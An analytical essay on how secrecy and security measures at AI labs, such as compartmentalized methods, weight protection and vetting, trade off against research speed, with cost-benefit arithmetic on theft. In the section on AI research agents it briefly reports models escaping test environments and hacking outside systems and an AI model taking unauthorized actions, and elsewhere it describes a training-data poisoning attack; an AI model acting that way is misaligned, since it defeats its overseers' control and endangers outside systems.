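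Donada, Mothe and Alegre (2021), in *Managing skunkworks to achieve ambidexterity*, studied a secret project at a large French carmaker. Secrecy, urgency and autonomy helped the team explore a new technology but later contributed to the company's failure to exploit it. The project wasn't a response to any specific market demand. Oltra studied a secret project at the French carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën and identified seven staffing practices that supported it, including "extreme empowerment," which doesn't require secrecy.

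Apple is just as hard to interpret. Scott Forstall, who led the iPhone's software, testified in 2012 that Steve Jobs barred him from hiring outsiders to work on the interface but let him recruit anyone inside the company. His team worked on a locked floor. Apple also had separate groups develop rival designs, one based on the iPod's click wheel and the other on a touchscreen, and Jobs could compare them. In that respect he resembles Dasaratha and He's executive, but Apple could also afford to try two designs at once. Secrecy probably helped Apple surprise competitors and get publicity for its launches, which increases sales but doesn't improve the research.

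Apple was also secretive about its car project, which it abandoned in 2024 after spending about a decade and, according to The New York Times, more than $10 billion on it. Smaller failures are easier to hide. In the 1950s Skunk Works tried to develop a hydrogen-fueled spy plane called Suntan. Johnson decided it couldn't fly far enough, the Air Force canceled it, and the public heard little about it until the 1970s.

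Hidden failures can make secrecy look far more effective than it is. Suppose companies run 100 secret projects and 100 open ones, and ten of each succeed. Outsiders hear about every success, but about only 10% of the secret failures and 80% of the open ones. Among the projects they know about, 53% of the secret ones succeeded, compared with 12% of the open ones. This example gives both kinds of project the same true success rate, but secret projects may fail more often, as Joseph and Poznansky argue.

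### Walls around a team and walls inside it

Secrecy around a whole team can keep out interference while letting its members talk freely. The scientists Courpasson and Younès studied grew closer because they all shared the secret, and Johnson's designers could walk over to the workshop. Compartmentalization inside a team removes these advantages. The best arguments for it, independent thinking and the silo model, both depend on someone combining the separate results.

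However, secrecy around a team also separates it from the rest of the organization. If a company keeps every team's work secret from the others, its research is compartmentalized, even if people talk openly within each team. How much this hurts depends on who is on the team. A secret team that includes a production engineer and someone who knows the customers can catch problems that designers alone would miss.

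Secrecy probably helps a research team most early on, when an idea is easy to dismiss and few people are needed to test it. Joseph and Poznansky expect this too, and note that even secretive agencies may share a project more widely later to refine it. A team that stays hidden until its product is finished may find out too late that nobody can manufacture it or wants to buy it.

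## What do AI labs restrict, and what would stricter rules add?

AI labs keep information from outsiders and also restrict what their own teams can share with each other. How much the internal restrictions hurt research depends largely on what a lab is protecting. Hiding an algorithm from researchers hurts more than preventing them from copying model weights, because they can still use weights they can't copy but can't build on a method they don't know about.

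### Why weights are easier to protect than methods

Model weights are files on a known set of machines. A lab can encrypt them, record who uses them and limit how fast data leaves those machines, while its researchers keep discussing everything they learned from training the model. Most researchers don't need their own copy, because they can send the model questions or run experiments on it through software on the protected machines.

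The size of the files also makes model weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the lab lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave its research machines, a thief would need about five and a half years to get the whole model out. A gigabyte holds several hundred thousand pages of text, so people who mostly write code and messages would rarely notice the limit. The limit is harder to apply to the machines that serve customers. A billion replies of 2 kilobytes each also come to 2 terabytes, so the lab would have to check that the outgoing traffic consists of replies.

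Some researchers need more direct access to the weights. People who study what happens inside a model have to read its internal numbers, and engineers who make it run faster have to change the software that handles those numbers. Protecting weights can slow these people down considerably, but it doesn't restrict whom they can talk to.

A traffic limit would not stop an algorithmic secret from leaking. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that some of the company's secrets were like a one-line equation, though others were more complicated. Anthropic calls its methods for training models more efficiently "compute multipliers," because they have the same effect as owning more computers. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result is a multiplier of two.

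*Compute Multipliers* (2023), a researcher's blog post, reports that Amodei considers methods that save computation among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. The post also argues that all machine-learning scientists, except those looking for new uses of existing techniques, should be testing whether a discovery saves computation. If so, a rule limiting who may know about efficiency gains affects most of a lab's research and can't be confined to one secret project.

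### How Anthropic divided up its methods

By the time of the interview, Anthropic had spent a few months limiting knowledge of each compute multiplier to the people who needed it. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. A very small number of people could leak all the secrets, and a larger number could leak one. If a company of 1,000 people let everyone know every secret, he said, it would be guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. At the 0.1% yearly risk per person used earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63%. The risk would have to be about 0.5% per person to make a leak almost certain.

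Dividing secrets this way makes leaks smaller but not necessarily rarer. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and ten multipliers, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year. If everyone knows all ten multipliers, there is a 26% chance that somebody leaks that year, and the lab could lose all ten. If a different group of 30 people knows each multiplier, the chance is still 26%, but each leaker can give away only one. The expected number of lost secrets falls by about 90%.

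The drawback is that methods can affect each other. Two methods that each double efficiency might quadruple it together, or they might do little more than double it because both remove the same waste. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and none of the 300 researchers would know both methods in any pair. The few people who knew all ten could arrange the tests, but they would have to guess which combinations were worth trying.

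Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies, so some compartmentalization is evidently compatible with fast research, though this doesn't show that the policy did little harm. The company was small at the time, with roughly 150 people by Amodei's comparison. If a few dozen people know each method, it is unknown to most of the staff at a company of 150 and to nearly everyone at a company of several thousand.

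### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI's version of need-to-know is called "information tenting." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that only people admitted to a project can get information about it, which limits what code and data teams can share and even what they can discuss with each other. According to The Decoder, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff needed access to the project to discuss it with the people working on it.

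One person complained that you "either had everything or nothing," but added that OpenAI later got better at telling people what they needed to know without revealing the rest. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. All three articles draw on the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, so they count as one piece of evidence. The complaint is believable because an all-or-nothing rule is bound to shut out people who need one detail. But none of the articles reports how much time any project lost, and OpenAI finished o1 under these rules.

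Other OpenAI employees thought the company was too open. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the company's practices who said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to it could see details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the widely used services GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models.

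Both complaints could be true. A company can restrict access to one project and leave most of its other code open, and some of the warnings date from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, well before the crackdown. People who talk to reporters also tend to have grievances. The accounts suggest that OpenAI's restrictions were uneven, so its success is poor evidence about either strict secrecy or full openness.

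Some staff left meetings with OpenAI's leaders convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), originally a New York Times article, describes two employees who warned executives about security around model testing. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

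These stories are good evidence that managers expected security to slow them down, but much weaker evidence of how much it would have. A manager with a launch date can easily foresee the two weeks a security review would take, but not the later weeks of repairs it might prevent. OpenAI's priorities have apparently shifted since then. In August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

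### The delay that Anthropic reported

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) dates the disclosure to October 26. The disclosure is firmer evidence than an anonymous complaint because investors can sue a company that misstates facts in a prospectus.

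On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes the reason as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment," where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that make its models more capable. The two announcements may describe the same delay, so adding them together could count it twice.

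A one-off delay of six weeks loses about as much time as a 5% slowdown lasting 2.3 years. But Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of research to securing model weights. Part of the delay was for alignment, though Amodei did not say how much. Researchers could also keep running smaller experiments while they waited, and the computers were presumably free for other work. The delay could still grow, however, as *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to wait longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

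The delay is also poor evidence about internal secrecy. Anthropic was waiting for protections to be ready, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it stopped colleagues from sharing what they knew. A lab that finished the same protections before it needed them might have had no delay.

Earlier in the year Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features, some pretraining researchers also took on security work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security targets before it could go back. If the 150 engineers stayed an average of four months, which is only a guess, the work took 50 engineer-years. Most of this is more like spending on guards than productivity lost to secrecy, because the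 company was paying for protection, not withholding information from anyone. But the company still lost the features those engineers would have built.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims larger sacrifices, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim covers many decisions besides security. Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that better security was worth the wait, or that a careful company was less likely to get into trouble with regulators, so we can't use the share price to isolate the delay's effect on research.

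### What stricter security would involve

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, gave the industry a common scale for protecting weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack it should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with up to $1,000 |
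| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with up to $1 billion |

The lowest levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as keeping software up to date and requiring a second proof of identity at login. To go further, a lab has to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people access them. For level five, RAND's team proposed completely isolated networks for training and research that involve the weights, physical limits on how much data can leave, and hardware that lets people use the weights without being able to read them. The team thought no lab could reach this level yet, and that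 reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Amodei seems to have had a similar scale in mind in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. One of Anthropic's goals was to make attacking the company cost more than training a comparable model. It had not reached that goal in 2023, and Amodei said that a state would succeed if stealing the weights were its top priority.

RAND's security levels are about protecting model weights. Isolated networks and staff vetting would also give algorithmic secrets some protection, but someone at a lab that had reached level five could still reveal its best method in conversation. To protect its methods as strongly as its weights, an AI company has to restrict what people tell each other, which the levels don't require.

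Since 2024, most of the work on the highest security levels has been technical. The SL5 Task Force, formed in 2025, is working out how labs could reach level five if they had to. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the hardware even while a program is using it, ranked fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because new hardware is expensive and slow to develop.

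None of the survey's top ten priorities was to limit what researchers may tell each other. The experts may have thought technical protection was a better use of money, or they may have suggested engineering measures because the survey was about security engineering. Some of the people behind the survey disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

Protecting models against sabotage could call for more openness. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) focuses mainly on attackers who secretly change how a model behaves, for example by planting harmful text in its training data. An employee must be able to change the data or the code to do this, so a lab could require a second person to approve every change. It could still let many people read both, so that more of them might spot something odd. But read access also helps attackers. In a hypothetical attack in the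 paper, spies study how a company filters its training data and then write text that will pass the filters.

The European Union's rules leave more of the choice to companies. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a government. The suggested measures include a register of where unreleased weights are stored, background checks on people who might get access to them, and strict limits on who can reach them through unprotected software. These measures also focus on weights, so a company could follow them without restricting most conversations between researchers.

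### What the labs' own frameworks admit

Leading labs have published frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, but the frameworks don't estimate how much that security would slow research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework acknowledges that stricter measures may slow innovation and make AI less widely available. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors, according to EconoTimes. Lawyers include nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean the company expects a large effect.

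When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights and required two people to authorize access to the weights. It did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had lasting access to the systems that process the weights. This exception probably saved researchers a lot of trouble, because a lab can stop many outsiders with measures that staff hardly notice, but to stop a trusted engineer it has to monitor the engineer's daily work.

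### Which measures interrupt researchers most?

The table below orders the main measures by how much they are likely to interrupt daily work, from least to most. The order is based on how the measures work, because the labs haven't published how much delay each one causes.

| Measure | Mainly protects | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and traffic limits on machines that hold weights | Weights | Almost nothing, except when moving very large files |
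| Records of who opened which file | Both | Very little, though some may dislike being watched |
| A second person's approval to reach the weights | Weights | A wait each time, for the few who need it |
| No internet connection without approval | Both | A request for each new tool or website |
| A completely isolated research network | Both | Separate computers, and slow transfers in and out |
| Need-to-know rules between teams | Algorithmic secrets | Possibly nothing at all |

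The labs already use some measures from the middle of the table. OpenAI keeps its internal systems off the internet unless someone approves a connection, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

The number of people affected matters as much as the length of each wait. Suppose 50 of a lab's 500 researchers need a second person's approval twice a week and wait half an hour each time. The lab loses 50 hours a week out of 20,000, or 0.25% of its researchers' time. If an isolated network takes half an hour a day from all 500, the lab loses 1,250 hours a week, or more than 6%. People can do something else while they wait, so the losses would be smaller, but the lab would still lose far more time to the isolated network than to the approvals.

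Need-to-know rules are at the bottom of the table even though they may take no time. Researchers can't complain about missing a method they have never heard of, so a tented AI lab might get fewer complaints than HP Labs did and still lose more.

### AI agents that do research

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some of the labs' research. This makes the restrictions more important, because an agent can use only what it is allowed to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A rule that slowed its agents' research would therefore interfere with that plan.

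Agents work fast, so a fixed delay slows their work proportionally more. If a task takes a person 40 hours and requires four two-hour approvals, the approvals make it 20% longer. If an agent can do the same work in two hours, the same approvals make it take five times as long. The agent could start other tasks while it waits, and software could grant the routine approvals. But if people have to make every decision about access, those decisions may become the slowest part of the research.

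Deciding what a shared agent should know is also hard. If two researchers from different tents use the same agent, the lab could let it read everything that either may see, but then each could learn the other's secrets by asking it questions. Or the lab could limit it to what both may see, which might be very little. Giving each tent its own agents avoids the leak but isolates the agents from each other, and isolation hurt agents badly in Park and colleagues' puzzle games.

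Giving agents wide access is also dangerous. AsiaOne notes that the size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can sift through that much material. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device had used an AI tool meant for employees to look for documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Before such tools existed, an employee with broad access still had to know where to look. An agent that can search the whole company for one employee raises L, the loss from a leak in the earlier calculation, for everyone allowed to use it.

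However, labs can control an agent more precisely than a person. They can erase what it has read after a task, and nobody can hire it away. A lab could therefore have one agent read across all the tents and report only that two projects are about to repeat the same failed experiment, or that two methods are worth testing together. The agent would do some of the work of a research director who sees everything, without the director's shortage of time. But it would also be an especially valuable target for spies, and its reports might reveal more than the lab intended.

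The labs restrict agents partly because they don't fully trust them. Johnson reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked outside systems. Anthropic has since delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, and plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses new models to train their successors. These delays also slow research, but they shouldn't be attributed to secrecy, because a lab with no secrets would still have reason to accept them.

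### How labs could make security less of a burden

The easiest improvement is to answer access requests faster. An AI lab that answered within minutes, rather than two days like the company in WIPO's example, would lose less time and probably be more secure, because people would have less reason to keep private copies. OpenAI seems to have made a similar improvement when it began giving people access to parts of a project.

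Labs can also let researchers use a method without seeing how it works. One team could package its compute multiplier as software, and other teams could train models with it and report the results. Those teams would learn whether it works well with their own methods, which is much of what they need to know. But they would struggle to improve it or work out why it failed, so this approach suits finished methods better than new ones. The hardware module in Gekker and colleagues' list applies the same idea to weights.

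Timing may matter more than any particular tool. Security doesn't hold up training if a lab builds its protections while it is still developing the model, but it does if the lab waits until the model is ready to train. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to help pay for measures that a single company can't justify commercially. Public money would help most with isolated data centers and new hardware, which take years to build and which a company in a close race will be tempted to put off.

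Vetting could let a lab share its methods with more people, because each of them would be less likely to leak. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for much stricter security at AI labs, including government clearances for researchers. He pointed out that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give away the most valuable parts in an hour's conversation. That is encouraging, but trading firms often pay people to stay out of the industry for months after they leave, and California, where most of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

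A more serious drawback of clearances is that the American government normally gives them only to citizens, and the process can take many months. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China have since become citizens, but a lab that required clearances would still have to exclude many of its best people or set up a separate group for them, which would create a new compartment. Staff who felt the company suspected them because of where they were born might also leave, as people feared would happen at Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee case.

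Vetting designed for AI labs could avoid some of this. Gekker and colleagues propose checks adapted to people with access to sensitive AI systems. These checks needn't follow the government's citizenship rules. A lab could vet the few dozen people with access to model weights very thoroughly and everyone else more lightly. This would work less well for algorithmic secrets, because so many researchers contribute to them.

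Labs could also put an expiry date on each restriction, as the Defense Science Board's task force recommended in 1970 for military secrets. A training method that rivals are likely to find within six months doesn't need to stay restricted for three years. If each restriction ended automatically on a set date unless a manager gave a reason to extend it, the lab would avoid the wartime Patent Office's mistake of making secrecy easier to impose than to lift.

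## When do theft losses justify slower research?

Even well-designed security slows some research, so a lab has to judge whether the thefts that security prevents would do more harm than the delay. The most widely quoted estimate of theft losses is little help in making that judgment.

### Where the 1 to 3% figure comes from

Reports on trade secrets often cite an estimate that theft costs advanced economies 1 to 3% of GDP a year. The figure comes from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a nonprofit that helps companies protect their intellectual property. Passman, CREATe.org's chief executive, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (2014). Companies often don't know about their losses or won't disclose them, so the report did not measure trade secret theft. It collected estimates for other things and assumed that theft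 was on a similar scale.

| What the report used instead | Size as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees, worldwide | 5% |
| Illicit money flows out of developing countries | 3.7% |
| American tax evasion | 3.25% |
| Corruption, worldwide | 2.9% |
| American spending on research and development | 2.7% |
| Black markets, worldwide | 2.5% |
| Illegal drugs in the United States | 1.4% |
| Software piracy, worldwide | 0.1% |

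*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021) objects that the crimes used to estimate trade secret theft at 1 to 3% of GDP have nothing obvious in common with it except being illegal. Only four of the eight figures behind the estimate fall in that range, and one of those four is research spending, which isn't a crime. At 3% of GDP, thieves would take secrets worth more each year than the country spent on research. That is possible, since a secret can be worth more than it cost to develop, but the claim would need much better evidence.

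A commission on intellectual property theft later converted the 1 to 3% estimate into $180 billion to $540 billion a year for the United States, which made it look more precise without adding evidence. Searle also repeats the 1 to 3%, as an industry estimate, in a review that calls the evidence on trade secrets weak.

Court awards give a far lower figure, about $100 million a year in American trade secret cases between 1990 and 2019, according to Ciuriak and Ptashkina. This is certainly too low, because many victims never discover the theft and others don't sue. Ciuriak and Ptashkina also make an estimate based on shops, which lose about 1.6% of their stock, mostly to theft. They apply that rate to the $129 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019, and get about $2 billion a year for theft across borders, or 0.01% of GDP. Their estimate is more cautious,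 but nobody knows whether intellectual property is stolen at a similar rate to shop stock.

Even when a theft is known, its cost is hard to establish. Searle describes an American criminal case in which valuations of the same secrets ranged from $3 million to $65 million, depending on the method.

### What happens to companies after a theft

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of foreign economic espionage, of which 126 succeeded. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than expected from other firms in the same industry. Targets of failed thefts showed no such fall, which suggests that the successful thefts caused the decline. This comparison is convincing for revenue but less so for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed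 thefts could be due to chance.

A typical theft probably does less harm than this. The study can include only thefts that somebody detected and made public, which may well be the most serious. The revenue losses also came entirely from the half of cases where victims claimed the most damage. These losses were larger in industries that spend relatively little on research, probably because a stolen technology stays valuable longer there. If so, a stolen training method should do less lasting harm in AI, where methods soon go out of date.

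Firms that were victims of espionage did not become noticeably more secretive toward outsiders. They filed at least as many patents per research dollar as before and were no less likely to patent with inventors in China. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that firms may think restrictions would hurt them more than espionage does. But the researchers measured patents and hiring, so they could have missed any tightening of the firms' internal rules.

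### A thief's gain is not the victim's loss

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that informants in Western companies sent to the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. They used the Stasi's own logs to match this information to industries, and found that East German productivity caught up with West Germany's faster in industries where the Stasi had received more. They estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the actual level was 40% of West Germany's, it would have been about 35% without espionage.

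The earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), found no measurable effect of East German espionage on West German productivity. The two countries' firms sold in largely separate markets, so a West German company could keep its customers even after East Germany stole its designs.

Kao and Tadepalli found nearly the reverse. In industries that Chinese spies had targeted, American exports fell by 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports had no net gain. That drop is surprisingly large, and other changes in those industries may explain part of it. Still, the two studies give good reason not to estimate a victim's loss from a thief's gain, or a thief's gain from a victim's loss.

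Months of lead are a more useful unit than dollars for comparing theft with delay, because they don't depend on either side's sales. If a theft brings a rival three months closer, the victim has lost three months of lead. A company still has to decide what a month is worth.

### Thefts from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about its AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding also founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

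In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

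The Ding case is good evidence that one employee can copy secrets for almost a year. Accounts of it describe Ding's plans, not a working supercomputer, so they help little in estimating how much of its lead a company loses. As in the Waymo case, limits on bulk copying might have been enough to prevent the theft.

Other AI companies have lost secrets in different ways. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal forum in 2023, but had not reached the systems that held the company's models. Also in 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Mistral said in 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Restricting what research teams shared with each other might have reduced what the hacker at OpenAI could read,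 but it would not have prevented the other two leaks.

A lab can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next theft is, because a skilled intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a company that detects a theft may not disclose it.

### How much delay is worth accepting?

A lab can still work out how much delay would outweigh the benefit of a security measure. Suppose the measure slows research by a fraction s for T months. The lab ends up sT months behind where it would have been, and its lead over a rival whose pace has not changed shrinks by the same amount.

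Now suppose a theft during that period would cost the lab L months of lead, and the measure lowers the chance of the theft by q. (L was a sum of money in the earlier calculation of how many people to tell.) On average, the measure saves qL months. It pays when

sT < qL,

which means that the slowdown s has to be smaller than qL/T. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI lab.

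| Lead lost in a theft (L) | Fall in the chance of theft (q) | Period (T) | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1 | 24 months | 1.25% |
| 6 months | 0.3 | 24 months | 7.5% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 24 months | 25% |

Here q is the reduction in the probability of theft, so a measure that cuts that probability from 50% to 20% has a q of 0.3. In the middle row, a 7.5% slowdown loses 1.8 months over two years, and the measure saves 30% of six months, which is also 1.8 months.

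One-off delays are simpler because they can go straight into the comparison. Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, or about 1.4 months. The postponement didn't stop all research and wasn't entirely for security. If it had stopped all research solely for security, it would have had to cut the chance of a six-month theft by about 23 percentage points to be justified, or the chance of a 12-month theft by about 12 points.

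The loss from theft, L, also depends on who the thief is. A rival four months behind normally gains at most four months by copying everything, so a lab with a narrow lead can't justify slowing its research much to keep out its closest competitor. A less advanced country could gain years. A close rival with more computers or good secrets of its own is an exception, because it might combine those with the stolen secrets and overtake the lab.

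### Testing the rule

The 7.5% limit assumes that a theft always costs six months and that nothing else would have closed the gap. Neither is realistic.

Rivals often rediscover ideas. If a rival would find a training method itself after six months, stealing it after four months saves only two. If a theft is equally likely at any time in the six months, it saves the rival three months on average, so the lab should accept only half as much delay to prevent it as it would to prevent a theft on the first day.

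Rivals can also learn a method by hiring people who know it. Ciuriak and Ptashkina think that employees changing companies are the main way trade secrets leak in the United States. If a rival has a 40% chance of learning a method from a new employee anyway, preventing its theft helps only in the other 60% of cases. This weakens the argument for encryption more than the argument for compartmentalization, because compartmentalization also limits what departing staff know.

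A thief may be unable to use what it steals. Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany gained most in industries where it was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers there could understand what they received. In computers and electronics, which the Stasi targeted most, the gap with West Germany kept widening despite the stolen information. The Stasi gave its top rating to only 2.8% of the items it assessed for quality, and those items seem to have produced much of the benefit. Industries that received more stolen information also later filed fewer patents, so theft may have weakened East Germany's own research. An AI company that stole a half-explained method could have similar trouble, but it could run stolen weights as soon as it had enough computers.

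On the other hand, thefts recur. More than three quarters of Kao and Tadepalli's cases were in industries that spies targeted more than once. A lab that would otherwise face two similar thefts in two years can accept twice as much delay as a lab that would face one, provided the measure makes each theft less likely.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time to the middle row of the previous table. They are also illustrative.

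| Assumption added | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| The rival would find the method within six months anyway | 3.75% |
| There is a 40% chance that a new employee will bring it | 2.25% |
| The thief can use only half of what it takes | 1.13% |
| The lab faces two such thefts, not one | 2.25% |

Security that seemed clearly worthwhile at a 5% slowdown no longer does. But it could easily be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of weights that a rival could use immediately and would otherwise need a year to match.

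If a permanent spy passes on every advance, the lab can't build a lead by working faster, because its rival gets the extra progress too. Suppose the spy keeps the rival only one month behind, and that the rival would otherwise be seven months behind after two years. A measure certain to remove the spy could then slow the lab's research by up to 25% over those two years without reducing its lead below one month.

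### When a theft would hurt other people

A company has much less reason to count other people's losses from a theft than its own. If criminals stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm.

Suppose a month of lead is worth $500 million to a lab, so losing six months costs it $3 billion. With a q of 0.3 over 24 months, it should accept a slowdown of up to 7.5%, as before. If the theft would also do $6 billion of damage to other people, the total loss is $9 billion, and the limit for society rises to 22.5%. Rejecting a measure that slowed research by 10% would then make sense for the lab's shareholders but leave the public worse off.

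However, the public also loses when useful research arrives late. If each month of delay costs the lab's customers another $500 million in benefits, society's limit falls to 11.25%. The answer therefore depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be and how much good the delayed research would do, both of which are very uncertain.

The public may want less protection for ordinary commercial secrets than companies do. A company loses money when a former employee takes a cheaper way of running models to a domestic competitor, but customers may get lower prices. Society has much more reason to want security against thieves who would use a model to hurt people.

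Governments can also reduce theft by threatening sanctions, which doesn't slow research because it doesn't restrict researchers' access to files. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Deterrence may not work against a state that expects to remain undetected.

### What changes if every domestic lab has to comply

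If only one lab adopts strict security, it may fall behind its competitors. A law binding every lab in the country removes most of this risk. If the law slows them all by 5% for two years, each does 1.2 months less work and their ranking stays the same. But they all lose 1.2 months relative to foreign rivals that the law doesn't cover, unless the law prevents enough theft to offset this.

Security could also change which labs are ahead, because large labs can afford it more easily. A company with thousands of researchers can build an isolated network and hire a team to make it convenient to use, while a small company may have to take engineers away from research.

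A rule that applies to all labs can also prevent much more theft than one lab acting alone. Suppose four labs have similar secrets, a foreign rival needs to rob only one of them, and each lab has an independent 30% chance of being robbed over two years. The rival then has a 76% chance of robbing at least one lab. If one lab cuts its risk to 10%, that chance falls only to 69%, but if all four do, it falls to 34%.

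If a theft would shorten the country's lead by six months, security measures at one lab alone justify slowing research by only about 1.7%, while joint measures across labs justify about 10%. This is a strong argument for common standards if the labs have similar secrets. The argument is weaker if one lab is far ahead, because a rival would gain much less by stealing from the others.

### Heavy security or speed?

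People who favor heavy security can argue that a theft of weights is irreversible, while a lab can make up for a slow month later. The lab can't recall a stolen model or stop the thief from removing its safeguards. Strong protection also takes years to build, so a lab that waits for proof of spies inside will start too late. And once AI systems do much of a lab's research, stealing one is a little like stealing the lab's research staff, which could make L far larger than in past industrial thefts.

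One argument against restrictions is that they are certain to slow research but may not prevent theft. A lab might slow its research by 10% and still lose its secrets to a determined state. Delays may also compound, because if better models speed up work on the next ones, a lab that is a month late now could be more than a month late in two years. The same restrictions can slow safety work, which benefits from people in different teams noticing each other's mistakes.

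The risk of irreversible harm from theft is mainly a reason to protect model weights, and a lab can do much of that without limiting what its researchers discuss. The concern about slower research applies most to limits on what research teams share with each other, and those limits protect methods that rivals may soon find anyway.

Some people see slower AI research as a good thing. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. If AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, the delay caused by security measures is a benefit, and a measure could be worthwhile even if it prevented no theft.

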